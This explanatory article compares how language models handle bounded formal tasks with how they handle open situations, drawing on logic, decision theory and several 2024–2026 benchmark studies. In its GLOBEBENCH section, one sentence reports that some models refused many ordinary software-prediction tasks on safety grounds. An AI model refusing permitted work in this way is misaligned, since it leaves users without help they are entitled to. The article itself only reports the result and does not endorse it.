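# How language models reason in open-ended situations compared with bounded formal tasks

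## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become very strong at formal problems. One of them recently solved the unit distance problem, an old question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Steven Strogatz recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether this strength carries over to situations where nobody has fixed the rules, listed the facts or said what counts as success. A common claim is that it carries over poorly, because the models are poor at judging what they don't know and allow too little for events that nobody mentioned.

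A bounded task is one whose facts, permitted moves and test of success are all stated before work starts. An example is finding the shortest route for a van that leaves a depot, visits customers A, B and C once each, and returns. The depot is 4 km from A, 7 km from B and 5 km from C; A to B is 3 km, B to C is 4 km and A to C is 6 km. Ignoring direction, only three routes are possible. Going from the depot to A, then B, then C and back is 16 km. The other two routes are 21 km each, so the first is the shortest, and anyone can check this by adding the distances.

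In practice, the city might have closed a bridge on the road from A to B that morning without the person planning the round knowing. The sixteen-kilometre route would still be the correct solution to the puzzle, but it would be bad advice. A good dispatcher might check the traffic notices, leave some slack before the last appointment, or ring customer B to ask whether eleven o'clock really matters. The puzzle includes none of these options, and nobody could list everything that might go wrong. This is an open situation, meaning that some of the relevant facts, possible outcomes or standards of success are missing and may be impossible to list.

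Keyon Vafa of Harvard and coworkers at MIT and Cornell ran a similar test by training a language model on New York taxi journeys, according to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM. The model produced usable routes, but a street map drawn from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that Manhattan does not have. When the request included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. The experiment is only suggestive. The request mentioned the closures, which makes the test easier than the wet Tuesday example, and a model trained only on taxi journeys is a poor stand-in for one whose training text covers much of the internet.

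### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its basic task is to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the training in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, calculates how much each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and changes the weights to make that word more probable.

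The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual word. The error is 1.61 if the network gave "deserved" a probability of 20%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The training text is a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, had about 175 billion weights, and later models are probably much larger. Companies then train the network further on human judgements. A worker picks the best of several replies to the same request, and the company uses many such choices to adjust the weights again.

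If a model gives the word "open" a 90% probability after "the bridge is", that number describes how such sentences tend to continue, not how likely the bridge is to be open. Part of the dispute is about how well a model can get from the first probability to the second.

Training with verifiable rewards adds a further stage. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training program shifts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The check compares the result with the known answer if the problem is a sum, and runs the code against tests if it is software. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), calls this the major new stage of 2025. He says that nobody has to program in the strategies that look to people like reasoning, because models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate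 calculations and to go back and forth until something works.

A reasoning model is a language model, usually produced by such training, that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI started the trend with o1 in September 2024, and nearly every other major laboratory had reasoning models by the end of 2025 (Willison, 2025).

Karpathy also said, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, that a model can practise a task in this way only if it can start again, make a great many attempts, and be rewarded for the result. The delivery puzzle meets all three conditions, because a computer can generate a million versions overnight and mark each one by addition. On the wet Tuesday, nobody can rerun the morning, one attempt takes a day, and if the van arrives late after a sensible detour, it is not obvious whether the planner deserves a reward. This is a reason to expect the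 training to help more with the puzzle than with the city, but only evidence can show how much of the skill carries over to the city.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and it is separate from skill. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 70% confidence in each answer. The model is calibrated if about 70 of the answers are right, and overconfident if only 50 are.

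Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model X states 60% confidence every time. It is calibrated, but its user can't tell which 40 answers to distrust. Model Y states 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right, then states 30% on the other half and gets 15 right. It is also calibrated, and much more useful because the user can see which answers to check. Model Z states 95% every time, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. All three have the same accuracy. Mitchell criticizes most benchmarks, the field's standard sets of test questions, for reporting only accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show how a model handles small changes to the questions. It also doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated.

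Abstention means declining to answer, or saying what is missing, when no reliable answer is available. For example, a dispatcher abstains by refusing to promise a route before hearing whether the bridge is open.

### Five statements in one claim

The claim that language models reason worse in open situations bundles together several things, and each of them can be true or false.

1. Language models do very well on bounded tasks.
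2. They do worse in open situations of comparable difficulty.
3. Part of the gap comes from not knowing what they do not know.
4. Part of it comes from poor probabilities for unexpected events, meaning events that received a very low probability or were not among the possibilities considered.
5. Training can repair this.

The words "of comparable difficulty" matter because a model might fail at an open-ended task for reasons unrelated to its openness. A morning of deliveries, for example, takes longer than a sum and has more steps. A fair comparison has to hold length and difficulty steady while making the task more open-ended, which is hard to arrange.

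Misjudging what one knows is also a different fault from misjudging the odds of a surprise. A model might accurately report that it has no information about the eastern suburbs, yet leave no room in its plan for a burst water main. Another might allow a sensible 5% for trouble on the road but make up a street name. Whether these faults can be fixed is a separate question. Training on more kinds of delivery trouble could improve performance without fixing either fault, because fewer situations would be new to the model.

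### Who makes the claim

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the claim in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They argue that the field largely overlooks "robustness to a qualitatively unknown future in an open world". They connect this to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who held that some uncertainties have no well-founded probability. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, which includes training with verifiable rewards, but extend the argument to language models. They concede that the failures of current models are "a moving target".

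Mitchell stays closer to observed behaviour. She writes in The Yale Review that today's systems are inconsistent, "lack a sense of when they should be confident or uncertain", and struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. "Jagged intelligence" is a current name for this unevenness. The journal chose to use the term in her title and added a subtitle about "dangerous unknowns". She says in her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that she had suggested the title "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

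One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, yet all the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with an irrelevant detail of this kind. This is brittleness, a large loss of performance after a change that should matter little or not at all. But the example is weak evidence of a gap between bounded and open-ended tasks, because the problem is bounded and includes everything needed to solve it. If anything, it counts against the idea that models are dependable on bounded tasks, at least for models from 2025 and earlier.

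Her argument about work fits the claim better. She says that jobs are more than collections of fixed tasks, and that a good score on the tasks is a poor guide to performance in the job. She recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She told Quanta Magazine that this is because the real job is much more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks. She may be right, but hospitals also have to consider liability, regulation and rising demand for scans, and Hinton was talking about image classifiers, so the shortage is weak evidence about how a language model reasons.

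Neither Mitchell nor Lehman and colleagues assert all five statements. Mitchell says little about probabilities for unexpected events and does not promise that training will fix the problem. Lehman and colleagues think the problem can be fixed, but doubt that further scaling will fix it unless the field's basic assumptions change.

### Who doubts it

Some people expect more computation and more varied training to close the gap by making models' abilities more general. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, discussed this idea in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Dwarkesh Patel objected that a model that needs verifiable tasks to learn from is not general. Amodei answered that models already show plenty of generalisation beyond such tasks, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026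 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

The commentary mostly agrees with Amodei, and adds that many tasks without an automatic check contain parts that have one. It also accepts that results outside the training distribution, the range of cases a model has practised on, are often good, "albeit less" so. That amounts to a mild form of the gap, so the remaining dispute is about how large the gap is and whether it will last. Not everyone who built these systems shares Amodei's confidence. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in the autumn of 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there was no easy fix.

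Other doubters, including some people who use the models daily for programming and research, think the models lack context rather than ability. A model serves many users who want different things, and its only information about each of them is what that user supplies. The dispatcher knows from years of experience that customer B shuts at noon, that the bridge floods and that last month's detour was a disaster, while the model gets only three addresses. These users say that when they write down all the relevant context, the model's advice comes close to their own or beats it.

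This reply has considerable merit, but anyone who makes it concedes that somebody has to realise that B's closing time matters and find it out. Some of the same users report that models do this badly when left to gather their own context, which is a large part of the work in an open situation. Two tests would help to separate the explanations. One is to give the model the missing facts and see whether the gap disappears. The other is to withhold them, leave the model free to ask, and see whether it does.

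## What separates a bounded task from an open situation

In the delivery puzzle, a person can conclude that no road is closed because none is mentioned as closed, but in the city with the closed bridge, the same omission is only weak evidence that the roads are open. Logicians worked out this difference in the 1970s while designing databases and programs with common sense. By then economists had been arguing for half a century about a related question, whether a person can put a probability on everything that might happen.

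### Timetables and allergies

A traveller who finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline's timetable will conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route. Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this rule the closed-world assumption. It treats any statement that can't be proved from the listed facts as false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement remains unknown if it can be neither proved nor disproved.

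Reiter's own example has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and a table with four entries: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, the obvious answer is c and d. But strict logic gives no names, because the table doesn't state that c or d does not teach B. Without the closed-world assumption, the table would also have to list the eight pairings that don't occur, and in a realistic database the negative facts would outnumber the positive ones by far more. The assumption makes those extra entries unnecessary but, as Reiter stresses, it requires a table with no gaps. If the school secretary isn't sure whether a teaches C and leaves the entry out, the assumption implies that a does not teach C.

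An airline decides which flights it runs and keeps a complete record of them, so a reader can conclude that a flight missing from its timetable isn't planned. A hospital chart contains only what someone has found out and written down. If a patient arrived unconscious an hour ago and his chart shows no allergy to penicillin, a nurse can't conclude that he has none, because nobody has been able to ask him. Even the timetable is complete only for certain questions. A reader can use it to check whether the airline plans to fly to Toulouse on Thursday, but not whether the pilots will be on strike.

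The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose the patient's daughter remembers that he is allergic to either penicillin or latex, but not which, and the nurse writes that down. Neither allergy can be inferred from the note, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the note. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of a restricted form, roughly one in which no entry lists alternatives without specifying which is true. People's knowledge of open situations often consists of such either-or statements.

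### A bridge that nobody mentioned

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, studied the same problem through an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowing boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. How can all six cross?

Three numbers describe any position: how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and 20 of them satisfy the rule about outnumbering, so a computer can search them all almost instantly. One solution takes eleven crossings: 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000. In the first three crossings, a missionary and a cannibal row over, the missionary brings the boat back, and two cannibals row over.

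In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines a man who hears the puzzle and suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When the questioner objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the man replies that it doesn't rule one out either. The questioner then rules out bridges, so the man proposes a helicopter. When he is shown the official solution, he complains that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

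Most people would call using a bridge cheating, although nothing in the puzzle's wording forbids it. Readers of puzzles follow a convention that nothing exists except what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. That convention doesn't apply at a real river. In a 1972 working note, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, McCarthy wrote that someone advising real missionaries would be inclined to ask whether there was a bridge, while someone reading a puzzle would dismiss the question. The facts of the story are the same in both cases, so the wording may not show whether a person who types it into a chatbot means it as a puzzle or a real situation.

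According to the note, McCarthy regarded the triples of numbers as the solution rather than the problem, because the hard part is getting to them from a wish to cross the river and general knowledge about boats. In bounded tasks generally, whoever sets the task has already done this work of turning a situation into a formal description.

Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. The hull must also be sound, the river must not be frozen, and the rower must not have a broken arm. Nobody can list all the preconditions of even an ordinary action like this, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem.

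His remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program starts with the general rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If those facts include no leak, it concludes that the boat can cross. If somebody adds that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise can never remove a conclusion that followed from the old ones.

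McCarthy treats this as a rule of inference in puzzles but only as a rule of conjecture in life. After making the conjecture, a program can act at once or first look for facts that would upset the plan. Choosing when to check is a large part of acting well in an open situation. For example, a sensible person might inspect a boat's hull before crossing a wide estuary but not before crossing a pond.

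The closely related frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. One rule covers the effect of painting on colour and another the effect of moving on position, but together they don't imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Excluding that possibility takes another rule, and so does nearly every other pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that is almost 50,000 extra rules. Logicians have more or less solved this version by assuming that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

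Philosophers took up the wider problem of how any reasoner works out which facts matter, and it remains open. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is. It can ignore the room temperature, but if there was a spoon in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. Some philosophers think the difficulty comes from storing knowledge as separate sentences, as the robots of classical AI did. A language model holds its knowledge in its weights, so it needs no list of 50,000 rules, but it still has to pick out what is relevant. Earlier models sometimes did this badly even when the problem was a sum, as with the smaller kiwis in the Apple study.

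### Savage's omelette

The statistician Leonard Savage built the theory of choice under uncertainty that most economists still use. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he describes a man making an omelette who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states of the world (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts, and each combination has a known consequence.

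Suppose each egg in the finished omelette is worth one point, washing a saucer subtracts 0.2 points, and *p* is the probability that the sixth egg is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is then worth 6(1 − *p*) on average, because a rotten egg ruins the whole omelette. Breaking it into the saucer first is worth 5.8 − *p*, and throwing it away is worth 5. The bowl is best if *p* is below 4%, the saucer is best between 4% and 80%, and throwing the egg away is best above 80%.

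The method requires a complete list of acts, states and consequences. Savage saw that a list might be too short, and that splitting the states could fix this in some cases. If the man isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, he can split the two states into four, according to whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Savage's main objection to continuing until the list covers the whole history of the universe was that such a description is vague, and that making it precise would probably leave something out.

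Savage also thought nobody could use the theory. Taken to its limit, it would require a person to choose a plan today for the rest of his life, down to the smallest detail, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He added that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. His son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), agrees that the theory was meant to find optimal choices only in what Savage called small worlds.

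Chess is hard to classify as a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that a game counts as a small world almost by definition. But *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and chess has far too many lines of play for that. "Small" seems to mean both that there is a complete list of possibilities and that the list is short enough to go through. Chess meets only the first condition. A complete list is what separates bounded tasks from open situations, while the length of the list affects how difficult a task is.

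### Risk, uncertainty and Friedman's objection

In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a probability has a sound basis, from uncertainty, where it has none. The basis can be a known mechanism, as with dice, or long records, as with the tables insurers keep of deaths at each age. Whether a new kind of shop will succeed in a particular street is uncertain in Knight's sense, because there is neither a known mechanism nor a long record from which to work out the probability.

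Milton Friedman, who wrote with Savage on the theory of choice, rejected the distinction. He argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay at most £30 for a ticket worth £100 if her new shop survives the year. She then behaves as if the shop had about a 30% chance of surviving, even if she has never thought about probabilities. Savage's mathematics supports this by showing that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though she had a probability for every state on the list.

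People who break the conditions can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose somebody assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. He will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

John Kay and Mervyn King defended Knight's side in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. In *Ergodicity*, Kay replies that the Dutch book argument works only in a small world, because nobody can establish elsewhere that a set of bets is certain to lose. He also denies that rational people have a price for every gamble. When they know little and suspect that others know more, he argues, they either assign no probability or sensibly refuse to act on the one they have. He cites the advice in *Guys and Dolls* to refuse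 a stranger's bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed pack and squirt cider in your ear, because you will lose.

Friedman has an easy answer to the story. A man who turns the stranger down may have a definite probability, which rose sharply when the stranger made the offer. Binmore's criticism is harder to answer. He points out that the usual argument assumes a person who will take one side or the other of any bet, and that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The shopkeeper could be consistent and still wildly overconfident. Her behaviour may reveal a probability, as Friedman argues, but Knight wanted to know whether that probability had any basis.

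Kay's other main point is that people often can't identify all the possible outcomes. If asked in 2015, a shopkeeper could have given odds that the government would close her shop during a pandemic, but the possibility probably never occurred to her. McCarthy made a similar point about the bridge. People picture the normal crossing before they think of bridges or sea monsters, or consider how probable they are. One response is to reserve some probability for a catch-all category of unlisted outcomes.

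Researchers can test a language model without settling this dispute. They can usually get the model to give a probability for any event they name, then check how accurate its probabilities were over many events. But they learn little from such a test about the events that nobody thought to name.

### Kinds of openness

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists seven reasons ordinary analysis can fail on a problem. The list is useful here because it includes both openness and other sources of difficulty.

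Two of the seven leave people without an agreed test of success. In an incommensurable problem, the values at stake have no common scale, as when a family has to weigh money against peace between siblings. In a transformative problem, the decision changes what the person wants, so it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences should count. In a radically uncertain problem, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, or any probabilities assigned to them would be arbitrary. In a non-stationary problem, the process changes over time, so past patterns may not continue.

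A problem can be computationally explosive, chaotic or out of distribution without being open. A computationally explosive problem has a best answer, but finding it would take too much computing. A chaotic process can follow fixed, known rules and still be unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. An out-of-distribution problem lies far outside the solver's experience.

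The paper has no separate entry for missing facts, but one of its examples involves them. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. There are therefore four kinds of openness to distinguish: missing facts, outcomes that nobody can fully list, changing rules, and the lack of an agreed test of success. Each calls for a different response, so a model could be good at handling one and bad at another. Daphne can ask a colleague for a missing fact, but no colleague can tell her everything that might go wrong, so the best she can do is leave a margin for error. If the rules change, she has to keep checking whether old habits still work. If nobody has agreed what success is, she has to ask the people affected what they want.

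Johnson and colleagues propose that developers give AI systems better metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage their own reasoning. A system would then notice what it doesn't know, seek the inputs it lacks, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the result is absurd. Johnson and colleagues also suggest ways to measure this kind of wisdom, train models in it and design systems that support it.

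### Difficulty, length, ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Whether a task is open or bounded doesn't depend on how hard or how long it is. Finding the best move in a complicated chess position is bounded and very hard, while choosing a present for a friend's dinner party is open and fairly easy. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers by hand is bounded, even though it takes 1,600 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. "Can this child have a peanut biscuit?" is a short question, but it is open because a safe answer may depend on a fact that nobody present knows.

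Ambiguity is harder to separate from openness. If a friend writes "meet me at the bank", she may mean the river or the building, and you can find out by asking. When all the possible meanings are known, ambiguity is a minor, fixable case of missing facts. Vague standards are harder to deal with. Kay notes that forecasters at the UK Met Office count as little as 0.1 mm of precipitation as rain. That makes "it will rain" precise enough to check, but a couple deciding whether to postpone a wedding wants to know something else. Defining the terms of an open question can often make it bounded, but the bounded question may no longer be the one that mattered.

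In tests of language models, unfamiliarity is the property most likely to be confused with openness. A newly invented board game with complete written rules is bounded, even though it is unfamiliar. A nurse's thousandth night shift is still an open situation, despite the nurse's experience. If a model plays the new game badly, that is evidence that its skills don't transfer well, not that it handles openness badly. A model may do well on the ward only because its training text described thousands of similar shifts.

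### Five cases

The table applies the four kinds of openness to cases that people might place on either side of the line.

| Case | Facts | Outcomes | Rules | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | all visible | all covered by the rules | fixed and known | fixed |
| Poker | some hidden, from a known set | all covered by the rules | fixed and known | fixed |
| Game with a secret rule | one crucial fact hidden | right or wrong at each try | fixed but unknown | fixed |
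| Diagnosis at the bedside | many missing | no complete list | fairly stable | partly agreed |
| Running a shop | many missing | no complete list | changing | open to dispute |

A task can be bounded even when some information is hidden, as in poker. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only her own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, each equally likely before the betting starts. This is risk in Knight's sense, because the probabilities are known. How often the opponent bluffs is closer to uncertainty, but he can still only fold, call or raise. A real game is less bounded, because someone may have marked the cards, and the rules don't cover that.

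In the card game Eleusis, the dealer thinks of a secret rule about which card may follow which, and the other players try to discover it by playing cards and hearing whether each one is allowed. The game is open to them at first because they don't know the rule. But the rule doesn't change and every try gets a clear answer, so after enough tries a good player works out the rule, and the game becomes bounded. Success at such games is evidence that a model can find missing facts by experiment. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would do in situations where the rules change or a wrong try does lasting harm.

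Medical diagnosis can be a bounded task or an open situation. An exam question describes the patient in a paragraph, includes the facts that matter, and offers five answers, one of which is correct. At the bedside, the patient may forget to mention a herbal remedy, a blank allergy field may mean that nobody asked, and the disease may not be among those the doctor has considered. Even the aim of treatment can be in dispute if one option offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one. A high exam score is evidence of medical knowledge, but the examiners have already selected the relevant facts and listed the possible answers.

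Running a shop is open in all four ways. The owner doesn't know what her customers would buy if she stocked it, can't list everything that might close the street, has to cope with new taxes and competitors, and may care about her reputation and sleep as well as her profit. Yet her work includes many bounded tasks, such as giving change, working out the tax on a sale or finding the cheapest supplier for a fixed order. Kay says that computers can deal with large worlds only by finding a similar small-world problem, which may or may not be a useful guide. He offers no evidence that this is unique to computers. The owner does the same whenever she reduces a decision about next winter to three columns in a spreadsheet, and she can make a serious mistake by choosing the wrong columns.

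## How performance changes when the bounds are loosened

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, in July 2025, the best language model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of them, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

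The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, after fixing 135 problems across FrontierMath and removing twelve. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose, probably because faulty answer keys had caused right answers to be marked wrong, so the 5% was somewhat too low. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the leading score on the corrected set still rose from roughly 88% in June to 97.6% in September.

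OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used to test GPT-5 Pro, along with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. If leaked answers explained GPT-5 Pro's success, it should have done better on the 28, but over two runs it solved three of those and five of the other 20. The numbers are small, though, and the model is an old one.

The first of the five statements, that language models do very well on bounded tasks, holds for some of the hardest problems they have been given, but it is less obvious whether it holds for easy ones.

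### Alice's sisters

Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is two, because Alice is his sister as well.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of models on four versions of this problem that differed only in their numbers, at least 30 times each. GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

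The researchers then changed the final question to ask how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The question about girls has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. The models mostly answered all three well, whatever the numbers, so they could read the sentence, add, and count Alice as a girl. They went wrong when they had to combine these steps and look at the family from the brother's point of view.

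Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the researchers published the problem, solved it almost perfectly, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related, still unpublished problem that featured both Alice and Bob. To test whether leaked examples could cause this, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on instances of the original problem. Its score on the original rose from almost zero to almost perfect, but its score on the related problem stayed poor.

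Reasoning models did better, but many remained erratic, and their scores on a mathematics competition were evidently a poor guide to their scores on the easier Alice problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, and 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 73% on AIME and 0.3% on the friends version. Another small model, s1.1-32B, scored 65% on AIME and 70% on the friends version.

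OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on the newer versions, and their scores varied only a little when the numbers in the problems changed. Nezhurina and colleagues say they can't rule out leaked examples there either. That's true, but if a low score counts as a deficit and a high one as a possible leak, a model with undisclosed training data can never pass. Versions written after a model's release would be a fairer test. All the models in the study date from 2023 to mid-2025, so saying that Astra has the same weakness would be a guess. The researchers also concede that their set of problems isn't very diverse.

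An older experiment suggests that one cause of such failures is that models do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text or the task is rare. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13 "stay" becomes "fgnl". The decoding procedure is the same for any message, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 also handled a shift of 13 much better than a shift of 12, which is no harder but over 100 times rarer on the internet.

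McCoy and colleagues trace this to the way the models learn. A network trained mostly to predict the next word tends strongly towards common sentences, even when the task is to decode an uncommon one. They claim only that unlikely answers are harder for the models, and they asked for answers without the step-by-step working that is known to raise scores. Reasoning models write out such working by default, so the 13% figure is out of date. If newer models keep any of this tendency, it will reduce accuracy most when the correct answer is unusual.

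Training with verifiable rewards doesn't necessarily fix this narrowness. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes an experiment in which small models received such training on sets of 1,000 mathematics problems. They improved by 38 percentage points on problems like those they had practised and by 19 on somewhat harder ones. They improved much less on problems that combined two practised skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and then using it to find the roots of a polynomial. When the practised method failed and a problem required a new one, their scores typically stayed near zero. All of these problems were bounded. Astra's record on FrontierMath shows that larger models with far more training do much better, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow practice than about today's best models.

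### Long records and hidden numbers

The best current models still fail many bounded tasks that involve a lot of bookkeeping. In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the record of everything that had happened so far in a piece of software, such as a game or a company's permissions system, and asked them to predict what the software would return after the next command. The researchers got the right answers by running the command. Astra was right on 49.57% of the 1,632 tasks, and the runner-up, Grok 4.6, on 28.13%. Some of Anthropic's models refused a large share of the tasks on safety grounds, which lowered their scores. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

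In one task, requests go through only if their sponsors' weighted votes reach a threshold. The first entry in the record gives formulas for calculating the weights from a number called the resource's capability. Over the next 720 turns, commands set or change that number 49 times, but the record never shows the resulting value. Astra worked out that it was 89 and correctly allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and denied the request, which would have been correct if the number had been 262.

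On average, the models succeeded 43.5% of the time when the command changed nothing, and 5.1% when it changed things that it didn't name. Nearly all of the tasks in the second group are long audits in which one wrong value fails the whole answer, so the low figure may not mean that the models failed to think of side effects, a failure that would hurt them in open situations. When Saban and colleagues compared nearer and more distant evidence in tasks built from the same template, the drop in success disappeared, although the longest tasks had no short counterparts. They warn that their design identifies the hard tasks but doesn't show what makes them hard.

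Open situations tend to be long and to depend on things that changed without notice, so a model that does worse on them than on bounded tasks may simply be losing track.

### The same questions with and without the facts

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the question the same and changing only what the model is told. A drug usually works through a chain of effects. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, for example, reduces the activity of a bacterial protein called PBP2. The researchers described patients in whom one link in the chain was missing or reversed, and the model had to choose whether the drug would still work, work partly, fail or do harm. In other cases, the drug had an unexpected new effect, and the model had to say whether it might now treat a different disease, and how.

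The prompt included the normal mechanism in one version, while the model had to recall it in the other. The table gives the share of correct answers for four OpenAI models and one small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Mechanism left out | Mechanism supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% |
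| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% |

The five models scored 17 to 29 percentage points lower without the facts. Four of them scored above 90% when given the facts, which supports the view that models lack context rather than the ability to reason.

However, part of the gap may come from errors in the answer key. The models did worst when the change was deep inside the chain. When a link there was missing, o3 gave the expected answer ("the drug will fail") only 15% of the time. On such questions, the models most often replied that the drug would still partly work because it had other routes to the disease. This counted as wrong because the reference database listed no other route. But the database is incomplete, and in one case the researchers found the other route through a web search. Treating unlisted routes as nonexistent is a closed-world assumption, and applying it to incomplete data is the mistake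 Reiter warned about.

If "partly" also counts as correct, o3's score rises from 15% to 85%. Averaged across the study's twelve kinds of question, the same change removes nearly half of the gap for o3 and o4-mini. Mohan and Karaletsos think the true score lies between the strict and lenient ones, because some of the "partly" answers were plainly bad. For example, when told that ceftriaxone now increased the activity of PBP2, o4-mini suggested that patients might need a higher dose, which would help the bacteria more.

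The models also commonly made mistakes about changes that had nothing to do with the drug. When the mechanism was left out, they often assumed that any interaction in the question must be part of it. That assumption is sensible in puzzles, which rarely include irrelevant details, but it can also lead a solver to subtract the smaller kiwis from a total when their size doesn't affect the count.

The study covers only one kind of openness, missing facts, and it's partly a memory test because those facts could have appeared in a model's training text. For eight of the twelve kinds of question, the researchers listed the possible answers, and nobody had to notice that something was missing or decide where to look for it.

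### Messy work and human judges

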